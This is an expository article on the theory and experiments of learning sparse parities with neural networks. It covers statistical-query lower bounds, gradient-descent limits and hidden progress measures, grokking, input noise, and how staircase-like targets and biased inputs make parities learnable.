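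A gradient that hardly depends on the target doesn't quite prove that training must fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients of the loss on a list of random inputs. The gradients for individual examples may still contain the information lost in the average, and even a very small signal in the average carries information if the average is exact. To prove failure formally, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that every gradient comes with a small arbitrary error, which can be far below the precision of the computer.

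### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

A learner with access to individual examples can find a parity quickly, using the method taught in schools for solving simultaneous equations. Write each bit as 0 or 1 again, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. The label is then

y = s₁x₁ ⊕ s₂x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙxₙ

Each example is a linear equation in the unknowns s₁ to sₙ. Suppose there are three bits and the learner sees these examples:

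| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ ⊕ s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 0 |

XORing the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The label is the parity of the first and third bits.

This is Gaussian elimination, and when the labels are correct it needs only slightly more examples than there are bits. With n bits and n + 10 random examples, the chance that more than one solution fits is below one in a thousand. For 100 bits, it takes 110 examples and roughly a million elementary operations, whatever the size of the parity. A method limited to statistical queries would need at least 1.7 billion averages to learn a ten-bit parity on the same 100 bits, and far more for larger ones.

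Elimination no longer works reliably when some labels are wrong. Each step combines equations, and the result is wrong whenever an odd number of the labels involved are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong and a step combines 25 equations, the result is correct only about 50.2% of the time. Dividing by 0.8 corrects an average for these wrong labels, but elimination has no similar correction because it treats every equation as exact.

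Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels. As Barak and colleagues describe, Michael Alekhnovich stated a version of this conjecture for sparse parities in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it. The conjecture implies that, even at a low error rate, every algorithm for sparse parity, not just those that use averages, needs time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. For unrestricted parities of n bits, the best general method that Reyzin reports takes time 2 to the power of roughly n/log n, which is faster than trying all 2ⁿ sets but still far too slow for large n.

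The conjecture is unproven, and a problem that is hard for statistical-query algorithms is not always hard to learn from noisy examples. Reyzin gives an admittedly artificial example, parities restricted to the first log n × log log n bits of the input. No efficient statistical-query algorithm exists for these parities, but the 2ⁿ/ˡᵒᵍ ⁿ-type method learns them efficiently despite the noise.

### How gradient descent can exceed statistical queries

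The average of a small batch of examples can reveal details that the average of the whole distribution does not. With one example per step, each gradient depends on a single input and its label. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that a specially constructed network trained this way can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network's starting weights depend on the algorithm it imitates, but not on the hidden set.

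Abbe and Sandon also prove that this stops being true when each step uses the full average gradient with a moderate amount of random noise. Their proof uses the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. For k-bit parities, this average is 1/C(n, k), the probability that the two are the same. They conclude that gradient descent under these conditions can learn random k-bit parities efficiently only if k stays constant as n grows.

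*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) then located the boundary. It depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, which is the size of the rounding steps when gradients are on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Condition | What gradient descent can learn, with the best choice of network |
|---|---|
| bρ is less than 1/8 | Anything learnable from examples |
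| bρ² is greater than a logarithmic factor | Only what statistical queries can learn |
| Neither condition holds | At least what statistical queries can learn, with the exact limit unknown |

If ρ is about 0.001, for example, the first condition holds for batches of up to about 120 examples. The second requires batches of around a million examples times the logarithmic factor, which grows slowly with the number of steps and parameters.

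The first result depends on recovering a complete example from averages. Suppose that the query asks what fraction of a batch of eight examples have a 1 as their first bit. The true answer must be a multiple of 1/8. If the learner receives 0.40 and the error is less than 1/16, the true fraction must be 0.375, so the exact number of examples is three. This allows the learner to extract an example as follows:

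1. Count how many examples in the batch start with 1, and choose 1 or 0 at random in proportion to the counts.
2. In a new batch, count how many examples match the bits chosen so far and, among those, how many have a 1 in each later position.
3. If several examples match, choose the next bit in proportion to the counts and return to step 2. If none match, try another batch.
4. If exactly one example matches, the counts for the later positions are each 0 or 1, and they spell out the rest of that example.

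The result has the same distribution as an ordinary random example. On average, the number of batches needed is at most proportional to the number of bits. After extracting enough examples, the learner can use Gaussian elimination. The method works only if several counts come from the same batch. Gradients meet this condition because every parameter's gradient uses the same examples. In Yang's model, each answer uses a separate sample, so his lower bound doesn't conflict with this result.

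Ordinary training arguably meets the first condition. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can distinguish numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by less than one part in ten million, so even batches of many thousands of examples would have bρ well below 1/8. The statistical-query bound therefore doesn't formally apply to much of the training done in practice, although Abbe and colleagues note that lower precision is also common.

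But the positive result is about a specially built network. Abbe and colleagues design it so that the gradients of certain weights supply the required counts and other parts of the network carry out the rest of the algorithm, and they use an activation function made for the purpose. There is no reason to expect a standard network with random starting weights to extract examples and solve equations this way. The result does show that a general proof of failure needs some assumption about the network, the precision or the batch size.

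### Parities chosen in advance

Textbooks state the statistical-query bound as a worst-case result, that for every algorithm there is some parity it cannot learn quickly. The proof above gives the slightly stronger result that a fixed algorithm fails on most parities. If we draw a ten-bit parity among 100 bits at random, a million queries with a tolerance of 0.01 have less than a 0.06% chance of detecting it.

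This still doesn't show that any particular parity is hard to learn, because an algorithm could test that one first. For the parity of all n bits, there is only one possible set, so the bound is trivial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the task isn't difficult if the set is known beforehand. They mention that a suitable LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one item at a time, can compute the parity of the whole string.

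Standard networks nevertheless have trouble with the parity of all the bits. Symmetry explains part of the difficulty for other parities. Abbe and Sandon argue that if the random starting weights follow the same distribution for every position, no position has an advantage, so the parity of a typical set of a given size is as hard to learn as that of a randomly chosen one. This helps explain the difficulty for sets of about half the positions, because there are so many of them, but not for the full set, which is the only set of its size.

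Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, close part of this gap. Their main theorem is about networks with one hidden layer of m units, which output

N(x) = Σ uⱼ × max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

A network of this kind with only k + 1 hidden units can compute any k-bit parity exactly. Training minimises the linear loss, which is minus the average of N(x)χ_S(x). A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0, and one that computes the parity has a loss of −1. The starting parameters are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each training step uses the gradient averaged over all inputs and adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

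For n of at least 30, the theorem requires the parity to have a minimum size:

k ≥ 72 × ln(6mnσ) and k ≥ 72 × ln(5mnσ²(T + 1))

where T is the number of steps. With a step size of η, the loss after T steps is then within e^(−k/18) of zero, with a probability of at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) × e^(−k/18)

Training almost certainly achieves nothing unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k. This holds for every set of the required size, including the set of all positions.

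The proof again relies on Fourier coefficients. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and a function that indicates whether the unit is active. That function is a weighted majority vote of the input bits. If the weights are equal, the correlation can be as large as about 1/√k. But Shoshani and Shamir prove that if the weights are random, the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4). For a parity of 100 bits, the typical correlation with random weights is below 0.00001, compared with about 0.1 for some votes with equal weights.

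The gradients are therefore tiny for almost all settings of the parameters, and the added noise obscures them. The parameters move almost as in a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach one of the rare regions with a useful gradient.

The constants in the theorem are large. For a network with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, trained for 10,000 steps with σ = 0.01, the theorem applies only to parities of at least 1,161 bits. Whatever the value of σ, the stated probability is above zero for 10,000 steps only if the parity has at least 166 bits. Networks in experiments fail on much smaller parities, so the theorem explains the trend better than it predicts the point of failure.

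Its assumptions are also narrow. Shoshani and Shamir extend the result to the more common squared loss, but only for a network with a single hidden unit. Such a unit can't compute a parity exactly, but for even k of at least 4, some setting of its parameters reduces the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²). Shoshani and Shamir prove that training fails to find even this small improvement when the parity is large enough.

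They leave open the cases of larger networks with squared loss and of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, whose noise comes from the choice of examples and varies by direction. They conjecture that parity is hard for a very wide range of networks to learn, but the conjecture must exclude some networks, since Abbe and colleagues' construction can learn any parity. Abbe and Boix-Adsera found a less extreme exception in 2022, showing that noisy gradient descent can make some progress on parities if the network has a bump-shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights.

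The fixed-parity theorem doesn't apply to parities of three or four bits, and the statistical-query bound allows them to be learned with a manageable amount of computation. Training experiments are needed to show whether standard networks come close to that limit.

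## Training experiments on sparse parity and the progress that loss curves hide

Ordinary neural networks can learn small sparse parities from random examples, although their accuracy stays at chance for most of the training. Barak and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with many kinds of network. They supplied new random examples at every step, so no network could succeed by memorising a training set, and they tried every combination of these settings:

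| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of input bits, n | 10, 20, 30 |
| Number of relevant bits, k | 2, 3, 4 |
| Batch size (examples per step) | 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 |
| Starting weights | Uniform, Gaussian or random signs |
| Loss function | Hinge, squared or cross-entropy |
| Network | 15 designs |

Six of the designs had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Three of these used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The other three used units that raise their weighted sum to the power k. Eight more designs used an unusual activation function, such as a sine wave, that lets a single hidden unit compute a parity. Flipping a relevant bit changes the unit's sum by a fixed amount, and a wave of the right frequency changes sign each time. The last design, the PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums together.

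A combination passed if, at the best of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples. All of the combinations, more than 13,000 in total, passed within 100,000 steps. The criterion is lenient, since 20 of the 25 runs could fail, but training became very reliable once the batches were large enough.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, passed only with batches of at least 16 examples. The same was true of networks with just k hidden units, barely enough to represent the parity.

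### How training time grows

For small n, the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the minimum that the statistical-query theorems give. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets of relevant bits, and networks that trained on one example at a time found the right set from at most 100,000 examples.

Barak and colleagues also ran finer-grained experiments, with n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8. The exponent got worse as n increased, so the growth rate they saw on small tasks does not hold indefinitely. These experiments give no reason to expect ordinary training to find a ten-bit parity among 100 bits.

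Because the inputs are uniform, success is good evidence that training can find a combination without any partial clues. It is much weaker evidence about natural data, where some bits may provide clues and simpler patterns may compete with the parity.

### Evidence against random search

In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. The exceptions were the networks with 100 or 1,000 units that raised their sums to the power k, whose error fell steadily from the start. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject one possible explanation for the plateau and sudden rise, which is that training moves at random until it happens to find the solution.

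One piece of evidence against random guessing is the distribution of training times. If each step were an independent guess, the first step would be as likely to succeed as any other, and about 1% of runs, or 10,000 in a million, would finish within the first 1% of the average time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw none succeed near the start, although some took much longer than usual.

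They also trained networks from the same starting weights on different random examples. These runs had similar loss curves and finished at similar times, while networks with different starting weights could take very different amounts of time. So the starting weights largely determine how long training takes.

A random search through the possible weights would also be far too slow. The chance that a network starts close to the solution shrinks exponentially with n, and is about one in a billion for n = 30. A search through sets of k bits would be fast enough, but nothing in the networks or their starting weights restricts training to such sets. The running time of that search would also grow in proportion to the number of sets, whereas the exponent for the networks' training time increased at larger n.

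### The signal in the first gradient

The alternative explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal about the relevant bits from the beginning. The simplest case is a single hidden unit with output σ(w·x), where σ is its activation function. With the linear loss from Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, minus the average of y·σ(w·x), the gradient for weight i is

∂L/∂wᵢ = −average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x)

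where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ removes that bit from the product, because xᵢ² = 1. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying by xᵢ adds it to the product. With S as the set of relevant bits, the gradient is therefore minus a Fourier coefficient of σ′(w·x):

- for a relevant bit, the coefficient at S without i, a set of k − 1 bits
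- for an irrelevant bit, the coefficient at S with i added, a set of k + 1 bits

Coefficients for larger sets are often smaller, so the relevant weights tend to receive larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. If the gap is γ and we can estimate every entry of the gradient to within γ/2, the k largest entries identify the relevant bits.

Suppose that n = 51, k = 2, all the weights are equal, and σ′ is the sign of the weighted sum. Then σ′ is the majority vote of the 51 bits. The coefficient for one bit is the probability that the other 50 bits tie, since that is the only case in which it decides the vote:

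C(50, 25) / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.112

The coefficient for three bits is −0.0023, 49 times smaller in magnitude. The gradients for the two relevant weights are therefore about 0.112 in magnitude, compared with 0.0023 for the other 49 weights.

For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it equals half the majority vote plus a constant. This halves both numbers, to 0.056 and 0.0011. If all the weights start at 1, a step of size 1 raises the relevant weights to 1.056 and lowers the others to 0.999. With about 10,000 examples, the two largest entries of the estimated gradient belong to the relevant weights more than 99% of the time.

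This doesn't contradict the fact that single bits are uncorrelated with the label. The gradient measures how the label correlates with a bit and the unit's activity together, and a majority vote contains a small component of every parity with an odd number of bits. These components shrink quickly as the number of bits increases:

| Relevant bits, k (n = 51, ReLU) | Gradient for relevant bits | Gradient for irrelevant bits | Approximate examples needed | Possible sets |
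|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 10,000 | 1,275 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 26 million | 249,900 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 7 billion | 18 million |

For odd k, the calculation gives no signal. Each coefficient then involves an even number of bits, and a majority vote's coefficients of this kind are all zero, because flipping every input reverses the vote but leaves the product of an even number of bits unchanged. Barak and colleagues note that a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, breaks this symmetry. Some of their networks couldn't learn three-bit parities without one.

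A single ReLU can't compute the parity, however. For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn it in two stages. The first step uses a very large batch and replaces the starting weights with the gradient, so that some hidden units respond almost entirely to the relevant bits. Because their biases differ, these units switch on at different totals of those bits. The remaining steps train only the output layer, which combines the units into a zigzag function that changes sign each time a relevant bit flips.

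The proof requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and a batch size that grows roughly as nᵏ, but the experiments also succeeded with other starting weights and with one example per step. To see whether the explanation could extend to these cases, Barak and colleagues calculated exact Fourier gaps for 15-bit inputs with uniform and Gaussian starting weights. Many were about as large as the gap for a majority vote, but the researchers have no general proof that the gaps are large enough.

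### Why accuracy stays flat

Accuracy can stay close to 50% until the relevant weights are large, even when they grow steadily. Barak and colleagues prove this for a simplified PolyNet that divides the input into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit. The network calculates a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums.

With the linear loss, the average gradient for every irrelevant weight is exactly zero. For a relevant weight, it is minus the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all the weights start at 1 and training follows the average gradient in very small steps, the relevant weights stay equal and their common value v grows according to

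dv/dt = vᵏ⁻¹

Growth accelerates because each relevant weight increases the gradients of the others. For k = 4, the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = ½.

A block's sum has the same sign as its relevant bit unless the irrelevant bits outweigh it. If q is the probability that the irrelevant part of a sum is smaller in size than v, the accuracy of the whole network is

accuracy = ½ + ½ × qᵏ

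The table shows the result for four blocks of 100 bits each.

| Share of total training time | Relevant weight, v | q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 0.16 | 50.03% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 0.31 | 50.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.69 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 0.999 | 99.7% |

After three quarters of the training time, the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only 0.03 percentage points. All four blocks contribute to the answer, so a small improvement in each has almost no effect until q is fairly large. Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the share of training time with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

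### Measures of hidden progress

Researchers can follow this growth inside the network while the loss is flat. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity calculated from the current state of training that helps predict how much longer training will take.

The most direct measure of hidden progress is the size of the relevant weights. In plots for a single sine-wave unit, these weights grew gradually from early in training, but the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the irrelevant weights.

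A researcher who doesn't know which bits are relevant can use the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ = max |wᵢ(now) − wᵢ(start)|

Random variation between batches moves every weight, but much of that movement cancels out over time, while the signal moves a relevant weight in the same direction at every step. In the example with n = 51 and k = 2, each single-example step has an average signal of 0.056, in units of the step size, and a random variation of about 0.7. If the weights stay so close to their starting values that the gradient doesn't change much, then after 160 steps the accumulated signal is about as large as the random movement, and after 10,000 steps it is about 560, compared with 70 for the random movement.

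Barak and colleagues found that ρ distinguished training on a parity from training on pure noise, even when loss and accuracy looked the same. They also found, over ten runs, that the Fourier gap of a sine-wave unit began somewhat smaller than the gap for a majority vote and tended to grow during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

The existence of a progress measure is weak evidence by itself. Barak and colleagues point out that a program that works through a fixed list of possible sets also has one, the number of sets it has tried. The weights provide better evidence because the ones that grow are the ones the gradient calculation predicts.

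Weight movement may also explain why training becomes less efficient at larger n. Ideally, the weights would stay at their starting values until the gradients had provided enough evidence to identify the relevant bits. Ordinary training changes the weights before then, which also changes the gradients. Barak and colleagues suggest that this drift causes the worsening exponent, although the growing Fourier gap of the sine-wave unit shows that movement can also help.

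### Width and luck

Adding hidden units speeds up parity learning far less than it would if each unit ran its own random search. In that case, a network with 1,000 units would find the parity about 1,000 times as fast as a network with one. Barak and colleagues trained networks with up to 3 million hidden units on three-bit parities with 30, 40 and 50 inputs, using 1,000 runs per setting. Training time levelled off at large widths.

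Extra width reduced the number of unusually long runs. Each hidden unit starts with its own random weights, some better than others. A wide network is more likely to contain units with good starting weights, but the relevant weights in those units still need time to grow.

In the proof for ReLU networks, a unit is useful only if all k relevant weights start with the same sign, which happens with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. That is one unit in eight for k = 4 and one in 512 for k = 10. The proof also needs several useful units with different biases, so the required width grows roughly as k × 2ᵏ.

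Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews later work on these questions, including a 2023 paper by Edelman and colleagues. That paper treats the statistical-query bound as a trade-off between data, computation, width and randomness, so more of one resource can partly make up for less of another. The levelling-off that Barak and colleagues observed shows that this trade-off has limits, at least between width and training time.

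Paren also describes a 2024 result by Kou and colleagues about sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so each weight moves by the same amount however weak its signal. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can use this method to learn sparse parities from an amount of data that matches the statistical-query bound.

### Learning from a limited set of examples

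When training examples are limited, a network can memorise them before it learns the parity. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on fixed sets of examples. With some training set sizes, it reached perfect training accuracy early but performed well on new examples only much later, a delay known as grokking. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, let the network succeed with fewer examples, but training failed when the decay was too strong.

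Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, explain grokking by dividing the network into two parts:

f(x) = W φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the representation, meaning the activations just before the final layer, and W is the readout, the final layer that turns them into an answer. The two can improve at different rates. One of their tests fits a new linear probe to the activations and compares its accuracy with the network's. If the probe does better on new examples, the activations contain useful information that the readout isn't using properly.

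Another test measures how well the representation separates the classes. It projects the activations onto random directions and finds the smallest number of directions a linear classifier needs to separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means a more robust separation.

Chou and colleagues applied these tests to three-bit parity among 40 inputs, modular addition, and the composition of permutations. They report that the readout quickly adapts to the training examples, while the representation improves slowly throughout the period before grokking. Kumar and colleagues had earlier theorised that the representation hardly changes at first and reorganises later.

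Memorisation can't fully explain the plateaus in the main experiments by Barak and colleagues, whose networks received new examples at every step and so had no training set to memorise. Slow growth of the relevant weights can produce a plateau whether or not the training set is limited. When it is limited, a readout that has adapted to the training examples can hide the improvement for longer.

More data usually reduces memorisation, but it can also slow training. Paren trained transformers on parities of half the input bits. The table gives average accuracies for 18 input bits, nine of which were relevant.

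| Training examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| New examples at every step | 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The transformers memorised the training set when it had 2,400 examples. When it had 80,000, they learned nothing in 10,000 steps but mastered the task when trained for 100,000. A transformer that fails after a fixed number of steps may therefore need only more training, or more repetition of the same examples.

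In Paren's experiments, by contrast, networks without attention (the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different positions) improved steadily with more data. They reliably learned parities with up to 16 inputs from 8,000 examples and up to 22 inputs from 80,000. For 16 inputs, 8,000 examples are only about an eighth of the possible strings, so memorisation could not have produced perfect test accuracy.

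### Errors in the input bits

Real data also contain errors. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the inputs. They calculated each label from the correct bits and then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained networks on the altered inputs and tested whether the networks had learned the function that maps the correct inputs to the labels.

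Since only an odd number of flips changes a parity, the parity of the altered bits matches the label with probability

½ + ½ × (1 − 2p)ᵏ

No other rule can predict the label more accurately from the altered bits. The same is true of a majority vote of an odd number of bits, although its accuracy falls more slowly:

| Chance that each bit flips | Best accuracy, four-bit parity | Best accuracy, five-bit majority |
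|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 70.5% | 84.4% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| 30% | 51.3% | 64.6% |

For a parity, flipping input bits has the same effect as making some of the labels wrong. With a four-bit parity, a 10% flip rate is equivalent to 29.5% wrong labels and reduces the correlation with the label to 0.41. Measuring that correlation as reliably as without the flips takes about six times as many examples.

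Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on four-bit parities among 20 inputs, with 5,000 training examples. They ran each type 300 times with different starting weights and training settings, and counted a run as successful if it reached 95% accuracy on correct inputs. Many runs of both types failed. The two types had similar success rates when the inputs had no errors, but transformers succeeded more often when the inputs contained errors. Transformers also learned odd-sized majorities more reliably. Even with modest error rates, the median transformer did better than the best of the 300 LSTMs.

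Transformers did much worse on randomly chosen functions. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 functions that depended on five to seven of ten input bits and trained transformers with flip rates of up to 30%. The transformers' accuracy on altered inputs was close to the best possible, but they often learned the wrong function for unaltered inputs.

This happens because the best rule for altered inputs can differ from the original function. In one of their experiments, the label was 1 when three or four of eight relevant bits were 1, and the flip rate was 20%. If an altered string has two 1s, there is a 51.8% chance that the original had three or four. The best guess for such a string is therefore 1, although the correct label for an unaltered string with two 1s is 0. A network that learns this rule mislabels about 11% of unaltered inputs.

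The rule that works best on altered inputs is also simpler in that it has lower sensitivity, which is the average number of bits that would each change a function's output if flipped alone. Its sensitivity is about 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the original function. Other studies have found that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, and in this experiment they moved towards the less sensitive rule. The LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training examples.

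Peters and colleagues then added a loss term that rewarded high sensitivity. The transformers learned the original function, but only when the reward's strength was within a narrow range.

Parity avoids this problem even though it is as sensitive as a function can be. It is still the best rule for altered inputs, and no simpler function offers a useful partial answer that a network biased toward simplicity could learn instead.

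Paren found a similar pattern with wrong labels. Transformers coped with them better than networks without attention, which often memorised the errors, but the transformers had more trouble with large parities. The comparison is only approximate, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

### Competition from easier patterns

Paren also tested what happens when easier patterns are available. Each input contained five small parities that matched the label 60% of the time and one parity that always matched it. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the five small parities would be right about 68% of the time. Only the parity that always matched could give 100% accuracy on new examples.

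With 8,000 training examples, both types of network reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but they had difficulty using the perfect parity once it had ten or more inputs, half of them relevant. When the small parities had only two inputs each, this difficulty appeared only at 14 inputs. The networks could fit the training set by combining the easier patterns with memorised examples, so they did not need to learn the perfect parity.

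Training on new examples at every step prevented memorisation and improved the accuracy of the networks without attention. The transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 training steps, and failed to learn the perfect parity at all when it was large.

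## How partial clues in the data make parity learnable

The easier patterns in Paren's experiments involved different bits from the perfect parity, so learning them did not help the networks learn the parity. A pattern that shares bits with a parity can make it much easier to find. The statistical-query theorems exclude such patterns by assuming uniform inputs and a label that is a single parity with nothing added to it. If either assumption fails, averages over the data may reveal the relevant bits one at a time.

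Some of these clues are already present in whatever the data describe. Others exist only because a teacher or task designer who knows the answer put them there, and a learner that only observes the world can't rely on those.

### Staircase targets

The simplest example compares the parity x₁x₂x₃ with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both depend on the same three bits, with uniform inputs. The sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so a network learns it by reducing the squared difference between its output and the target. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 3, with each term contributing 1.

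The earlier gradient calculation for a single ReLU with 51 inputs and equal starting weights shows how the extra terms help. The signal for weight i comes from multiplying the target by xᵢ.

1. For weight 1, multiplying the term x₁ by x₁ gives 1. This term alone produces a signal of ½, the fraction of inputs for which the unit is active, however many inputs there are.
2. For weight 2, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂ leaves x₁. The signal is the correlation between x₁ and the unit's activity, which is only 0.056 at the start. Once weight 1 is larger than all the other weights combined, the unit is active exactly when x₁ is +1, and the signal rises to ½.
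3. For weight 3, multiplying x₁x₂x₃ by x₃ leaves x₁x₂. If weights 1 and 2 are both large and the unit has a suitable bias, it is active only when both bits are +1, and the signal is ¼.

If the network fits the terms in this order, its error falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the signal for each relevant weight depends on the other two bits together, and no weight gets the strong early signal that starts the process.

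Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, tested a longer version with ten terms, from x₁ up to the product of the first ten bits, among 30 inputs. A five-layer network with 40 units per layer learned the ten-term sum almost perfectly, but with the same settings it made no real progress on the ten-bit parity alone. As it learned the sum, the Fourier coefficients of its output grew first for the shorter terms and last for the ten-bit term.

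"The Staircase Property" formally defines a staircase as a target in which every term of two or more bits extends another term by exactly one bit. The paper proves that a network can learn such targets in polynomial time, although the proof uses sparse random connections, units that square their inputs, and a procedure that trains one neuron at a time.

The value of the three-term sum also carries more information than the parity, about 1.8 bits compared with 1. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because a few dozen examples are enough in principle to identify a lone ten-bit parity among 30 inputs. The network had enough information but lacked averages that could reveal part of the answer.

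The clue here comes from the target itself. If a natural quantity contains the lower-order terms, an observer gets them along with the target, but finding out how often this happens requires measuring real data.

### Leap complexity

The majority vote of three bits is not a staircase by the 2021 definition, because its expansion has no two-bit term for x₁x₂x₃ to extend. Yet its single-bit terms reveal all three relevant bits. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) widened the definition to include such cases. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one bit that no earlier term contains.

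A very wide network with one hidden layer can learn a target that depends on a fixed number of bits from a number of examples proportional to n only if the target has the merged-staircase property. The property is also nearly sufficient, since training stalls only for rare choices of the target's coefficients, some of them symmetric.

Linear methods, which fit a weighted sum of features chosen before training, need at least on the order of n³ examples to learn either x₁x₂x₃ or the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The staircase's lower-order terms help only learners that can change their features during training.

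A target without the property may still contain some useful intermediate terms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with leap complexity. If S₁, …, Sₘ are the sets of bits in the target's terms, then

Leap(f) = min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one of its terms introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Majority has a leap of 1, and a single k-bit parity has a leap of k.

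They conjecture that ordinary networks trained on one new example per step need about n^(L−1) steps for a leap of L, or about n steps if L is 1. Their reasoning is that a unit starts with a signal of about n^(−(L−1)/2) for a group of L new bits, and the number of examples needed to detect a signal grows as one over its square. The table gives the resulting estimates for three targets that all contain the same six-bit parity, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

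| Target | Leap | Steps for a network | With n = 100 | Examples for a linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10 billion | At least n⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 | At least n⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n | 100 | At least n⁶ |

A single intermediate term at the halfway point therefore removes most of the computation needed for learning. In one of their experiments, the input had 100 bits, and the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error of a network with 300 hidden units fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new term.

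The general formula is still a conjecture. The 2023 paper proves it only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, and for networks whose layers train separately under limits on the size of the weights. For inputs made of bits, the paper proves a matching lower bound for learners that use only correlations with the label.

Leap complexity also leaves out some sources of difficulty. It treats all nonzero coefficients alike, although smaller ones take more examples to detect. It also measures only the difficulty of finding the relevant bits. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a target that adds x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … to a large parity of the same bits. The leap is 1 because each relevant bit can be detected from its own term, but a network may still have difficulty computing the parity after finding them all.

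### Biased inputs

The inputs can also provide a clue when the target is a single parity. Suppose the label is x₁x₂, and each bit is independently +1 with probability 0.75.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 9/16 | + |
| + | − | 3/16 | − |
| − | + | 3/16 | − |
| − | − | 1/16 | + |

When x₁ is +1, the label equals x₂, so it is +1 75% of the time. When x₁ is −1, the label is the opposite of x₂, so it is +1 only 25% of the time. The label is +1 in 62.5% of cases whatever the value of an irrelevant bit.

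A learner can detect this with simple averages. The average of x₁ times the label is 0.5, compared with 0.125 for an irrelevant bit. This gap of 0.375 is easy to find, even though most of the information about the label is still in the combination, with x₁ alone giving about 0.14 of a total 0.95 bits.

For k relevant bits with average value μ, the gap is μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹, which shrinks quickly as k grows unless the bias grows too. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, suggest making each bit +1 with probability 1 − 1/k. The numbers of examples below are order-of-magnitude estimates, calculated as 1/gap².

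| Relevant bits, k | Gap at 75% | Examples | Gap at 1 − 1/k | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.047 | 460 | 0.083 (80%) | 150 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 470,000 | 0.048 (90%) | 430 |
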